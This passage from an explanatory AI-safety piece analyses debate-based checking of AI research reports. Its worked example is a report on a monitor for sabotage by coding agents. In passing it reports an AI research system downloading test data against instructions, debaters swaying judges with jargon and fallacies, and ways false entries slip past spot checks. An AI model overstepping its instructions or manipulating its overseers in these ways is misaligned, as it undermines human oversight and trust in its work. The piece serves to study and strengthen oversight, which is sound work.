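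Lechner and colleagues also proved that, for any problem with a finite mistake bound d, cooperating debaters can keep the expected number of mistakes at or below 16kd. Their method is a form of redundancy, since it runs 4k copies of a learner and proposes the answer that most of them give. If d is small, a few wrong verdicts do little harm. They do not estimate d for any real task. A model trained on many kinds of question may learn from similar cases instead of having to try every argument.

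The lower bound for cooperating debaters also applies to opposed debaters, because a cooperating pair could copy whatever an opposed pair does. Opposed debaters may do much worse, though. In one example, cooperating debaters make at most one mistake, while opposed debaters who each minimise their own worst-case regret (their losses beyond the unavoidable ones) can be wrong in half of all rounds.

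The number k also limits the adversary, but it does not limit systematic human error in the same way. If lawyers never recognise the one argument that reveals the loophole, the debaters receive the same verdicts as they would if the contract were sound. More training with these lawyers will not reveal the loophole, even though they may misjudge only one debate in 500. If there were 100 revealing arguments and the lawyers failed to recognise ten of them, the debaters could still learn about the loophole from the other 90.

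## Checking a complete design against its error limit

Suppose an AI agent writes a research report claiming that a new monitor reliably catches sabotage by AI coding agents. Alice, the AI that defends the report, breaks it into about 1,000 yes-or-no questions for people to answer. The numbers in this example are illustrative.

### The design

The designer considers two error models. In the first, each answer has an independent 10 per cent chance of being wrong, which is optimistic compared with recent debate experiments. The second adds a misconception that makes people answer 3 per cent of the questions wrongly, all in one sub-argument.

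Alice's draft has 16 sub-arguments with 51 questions each, and the majority answer decides each sub-argument. Four further steps depend on one question each:

- Does the report's definition of sabotage cover what the company fears?
- Do the test tasks resemble real sabotage?
- Did the developers keep the test data away from the monitor?
- Does the score measure sabotage rather than careless coding?

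The conclusion holds only if all 20 parts hold. To find the critical steps, software reverses each of the 820 predicted answers in turn and recomputes the verdict. Four of the reversals change the verdict, so one wrong answer, or 0.12 per cent of the total, can change it. If people answer each of those four questions once, a sound report fails 34 per cent of the time.

Real research has steps like these. In *DiscoveryAgent*, Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) describe an AI research system that downloaded the test data for a protein-prediction task despite instructions not to. The download alone could have invalidated the test score, however good the rest of the work was. The researchers found it, restored an earlier state of the project and continued with tighter controls.

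The designer now replaces each critical question with 51 different questions about the same point. Questions about the test data, for example, might cover download logs, file dates and suspiciously good scores. The design then has 20 sub-arguments and 1,020 questions.

Evidence is rarely unanimous, so suppose the correct answers in every sub-argument split 41 to 10 in favour of the right conclusion. Sixteen wrong answers in one sub-argument would leave only 25 of its 51 answers supporting that conclusion and change the verdict. The smallest fraction of wrong answers that can change the verdict is 16 of the design's 1,020 answers, or 1.6 per cent.

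### Independent errors

If the report is false because the test tasks do not resemble real sabotage, the correct answers in that sub-argument are 10 "yes" and 41 "no", so Alice needs at least 16 false entries in her record to win a majority.

The judge puts 13 random questions from each sub-argument to people, 260 in total. If an answer disagrees with Alice's record, the judge asks more people until five of them give the same answer, which takes at most nine. This procedure misses all of Alice's false entries 0.7 per cent of the time. It rejects a sound report with a fully correct record 2.3 per cent of the time. Drawing the questions from the whole list instead would take about 300 checks for the same protection.

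People disagree with a correct record on about 26 of the 260 questions, and settling those disagreements takes about 144 more answers, for a total of 404. At 15 minutes per answer, this takes 101 hours. Judging all 1,020 questions once would take 255 hours.

The design passes this test. If people judged everything, they would give about 102 wrong answers, spread across the sub-arguments at about five each. The chance of a wrong verdict would be below one in 100,000. This result depends on the 10 per cent error rate. If the rate were 30 per cent, people judging every question once would reject a sound report more than 40 per cent of the time.

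### A shared misconception

Suppose the judges also believe that sabotage always makes code fail its tests. They therefore find the unrealistic test tasks convincing and wrongly answer "yes" to 31 of the 41 questions whose correct answer is "no". Apart from random slips, their answers in this sub-argument are now 41 "yes" and 10 "no", the same split as in a sound one. Alice can record these answers faithfully, and the spot checks will confirm them.

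| | Independent errors | Shared misconception |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers if people judge everything | About 102, scattered | 31 in one sub-argument, plus random slips |
| False report accepted after spot checks | 0.7% | 98% |
| False report accepted after judging everything | Below 0.001% | Above 99.99% |

The same design fails, and more checks of the same kind don't help. Buhl and colleagues suggest holding several debates on a finished paper and using it only if it is judged true in all of them. If the judges bring the same misconception to every debate, the paper will probably pass them all. A smaller misconception also weakens the spot checks. If people are wrong on only five questions in the false sub-argument, Alice needs 11 false entries instead of 16, and the spot checks miss them about 4 per cent of the time.

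Making every sub-argument longer does not solve the problem if the misconception still affects 3 per cent of all questions. With 20 equal sub-arguments, 3 per cent of the total equals 60 per cent of one sub-argument, whatever its length. With evidence split 41 to 10, a design can withstand a 3 per cent misconception only if it has ten or fewer equal sub-arguments, but this conclusion depends on 20 different claims being true. If the misconception instead affects a fixed set of 31 questions, adding about 50 questions that avoid it to the affected sub-argument would outweigh the errors. The designer would have to know which sub-argument is affected, or add the extra questions to all 20.

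A reviewer can look for such weaknesses with four tests, starting with the one that needs no new human answers.

### Test 1: search for the worst set of wrong answers

Software looks for the smallest set of answers whose reversal changes the verdict. In this design, it can simply count the margin in each sub-argument. Similarly, for their digit classifier, Guan and colleagues found the fewest changes that would alter the vote on each of the ten digits and took the smallest number.

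More complicated rules need an approximate search. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) studied websites that rank AI models by people's votes on pairs of answers, in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*. They estimated how much each vote contributed to the gap between two models, removed the most influential votes and recomputed the ranking exactly. On Chatbot Arena, removing 0.003 per cent of the votes this way changed the top-ranked model. The method took less than three minutes on a laptop for about 50,000 votes.

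The reviewer should also reverse answers at random. *Robustness of Approval-Based Multiwinner Voting Rules* (2026) separately examines how few changes can alter an election result and how likely a given number of random changes is to alter it. In this design, 102 random reversals almost never change the verdict, while 16 well-chosen ones always do.

A design fails if the search finds a set smaller than the error limit. Here the search found a set of 1.6 per cent, below the limit of 3 per cent, so the design fails. Recomputing the verdict confirms the failure with certainty. A pass is weaker evidence, because an approximate search can miss a smaller set. A pass also doesn't show that people's errors stay within the limit.

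### Test 2: plant known errors

The reviewer next inserts errors into copies of the report, mixes the altered passages with unaltered ones, and gives them to judges without saying which are which. Queen and colleagues did this with a paper written by their system. Eight people each had an hour to find errors. The four who had only the paper and its code found an average of 0.25 planted errors each. The four who also had the full research record and an AI agent to search it found an average of 3.5. The groups were tiny, but the result suggests that reviewers with only a paper and its code may miss nearly all the errors.

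Other researchers have tested AI reviewers in this way. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven that every system missed were omissions, such as a deleted statement that the researchers had reported all their measures. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) inserted 177 errors into astrophysics papers and 180 into machine-learning papers. The strongest systems found 57 to 73 per cent of the subtle errors, while the weakest missed even most of the blatant ones.

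The reviewer should count missed errors separately for each sub-argument. If there are 100 planted errors, five in each sub-argument, and judges miss them as often as they get the original questions wrong, they would miss about ten without the misconception and 12 with it. The total barely changes, but in the affected sub-argument they would miss three or more of the five about two thirds of the time. Such a cluster is a sign of failure, but it also appears by chance in about 16 per cent of designs without a misconception. The reviewer should therefore plant more errors in that sub-argument before deciding.

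Judges should also explain what is wrong with each passage they reject. Recchia and colleagues provide five datasets of long solutions with the errors marked, which can help train and test judges to do this. The unaltered passages measure false alarms, which Litvak's study did not cover. *To Err Is Human* (2025) measured both missed errors and false alarms for an AI checker. It planted 90 errors in 15 papers to see how many the checker found, and had people examine all 316 problems the checker reported in 60 published papers.

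The instructions also affect how thoroughly a reviewer checks. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI reviewer checked drafts of which 30 per cent contained a wrong figure. When the researchers told it that the rate was 3 per cent, it looked up about seven fewer figures per draft. Human judges may also check less carefully if they expect few errors.

Passing this test shows that judges can find errors like the planted ones. Litvak notes that nobody knows how well such errors represent those in real papers, and his own first batch was too easy. According to *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, training AI systems for human approval leaves the errors that reviewers are least likely to catch, which is a reason to expect real errors to differ from planted ones. AI agents may also make mistakes that a human would rarely make, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals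 the test's purpose to the model taking it. A reviewer who shares a misconception with the judges also won't think to plant an error that exposes it.

### Test 3: compare the debaters' questions with the test questions

The reviewer then runs trial debates, records which questions reach the judges, and sorts them by subject and type. Suppose 5 per cent of the questions used to test the judges were about whether the test tasks were realistic, but 40 per cent of the trial debates end on such a question. The measured error rate then no longer applies, and the reviewer has to test the judges again on the kinds of question the debaters choose.

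Similar proportions would pass, but debaters could still choose the hardest questions of each kind or change the wording. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, show how much wording can matter. They generated 68 debates about detective stories with known culprits. In 64 of them, they rewrote one side's arguments to use jargon, extra length, logical fallacies or anchoring, which gives undue weight to early information. They used these techniques equally often on the right and wrong sides.

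Across 369 human judges, the changes moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the manipulated side, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 2.9 to 14.2. The experiment was too small to show that any single technique had an effect. Liu and colleagues kept only manipulations that had swayed at least one of six AI judges, so an average debater might have less influence. Sorting the debates by subject would not have revealed these manipulations, because the stories and suspects stayed the same.

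### Test 4: ask different people in different words

Finally, the reviewer takes five questions from each sub-argument, rewrites them, and gives them to people with a different background and more time. For the monitor, these people could be security engineers who have investigated real sabotage. If they disagree with the original judges on several questions in one sub-argument, the reviewer should suspect a shared misconception and ask the new group all 51 questions.

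Litvak's results suggest that combining different AI models is more useful than running the same one repeatedly. Running one model three times caught no additional errors, while pooling several models raised the number caught from 71 to 91.

Correcting the original judges on one question may not make them more accurate on related ones. Carro and colleagues had people read a debate about one claim and then judge a related claim that depended on the same general belief. Their accuracy was 50.6 per cent before the debate and 58.4 per cent on the related claim afterwards, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

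Agreement between the two groups rules out misconceptions that only one of them holds. But if security engineers also believe that sabotage always makes code fail its tests, the report will still pass.

### The total cost

| Work | Hours with spot checks | Hours if people judge everything |
|---|---|---|
| Writing and checking 200 extra questions, 6 minutes each | 20 | 20 |
| Answering questions, 15 minutes each | 101 | 255 |
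| Planting and judging 100 errors, 30 minutes each | 50 | 50 |
| Asking 100 questions again, 30 minutes each | 50 | 50 |
| **Total** | **221** | **375** |

Spot checks save 41 per cent of the hours. The tests are necessary with or without spot checks, because judging everything does not protect against a shared misconception. If ten similar reports could share the extra questions and the tests, the time per report would fall to 113 hours with spot checks and 267 without.

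Checking the design this way still takes many human hours. In Buhl and colleagues' scenario, an AI agent works for 12 hours and replaces one to two weeks of human labour, so people could do the research themselves in less time than it takes to check it. Human checking on this scale makes sense only for reports with a lot at stake. Simulated judges would need far fewer human hours, but those that simulate people accurately would also copy their misconceptions.
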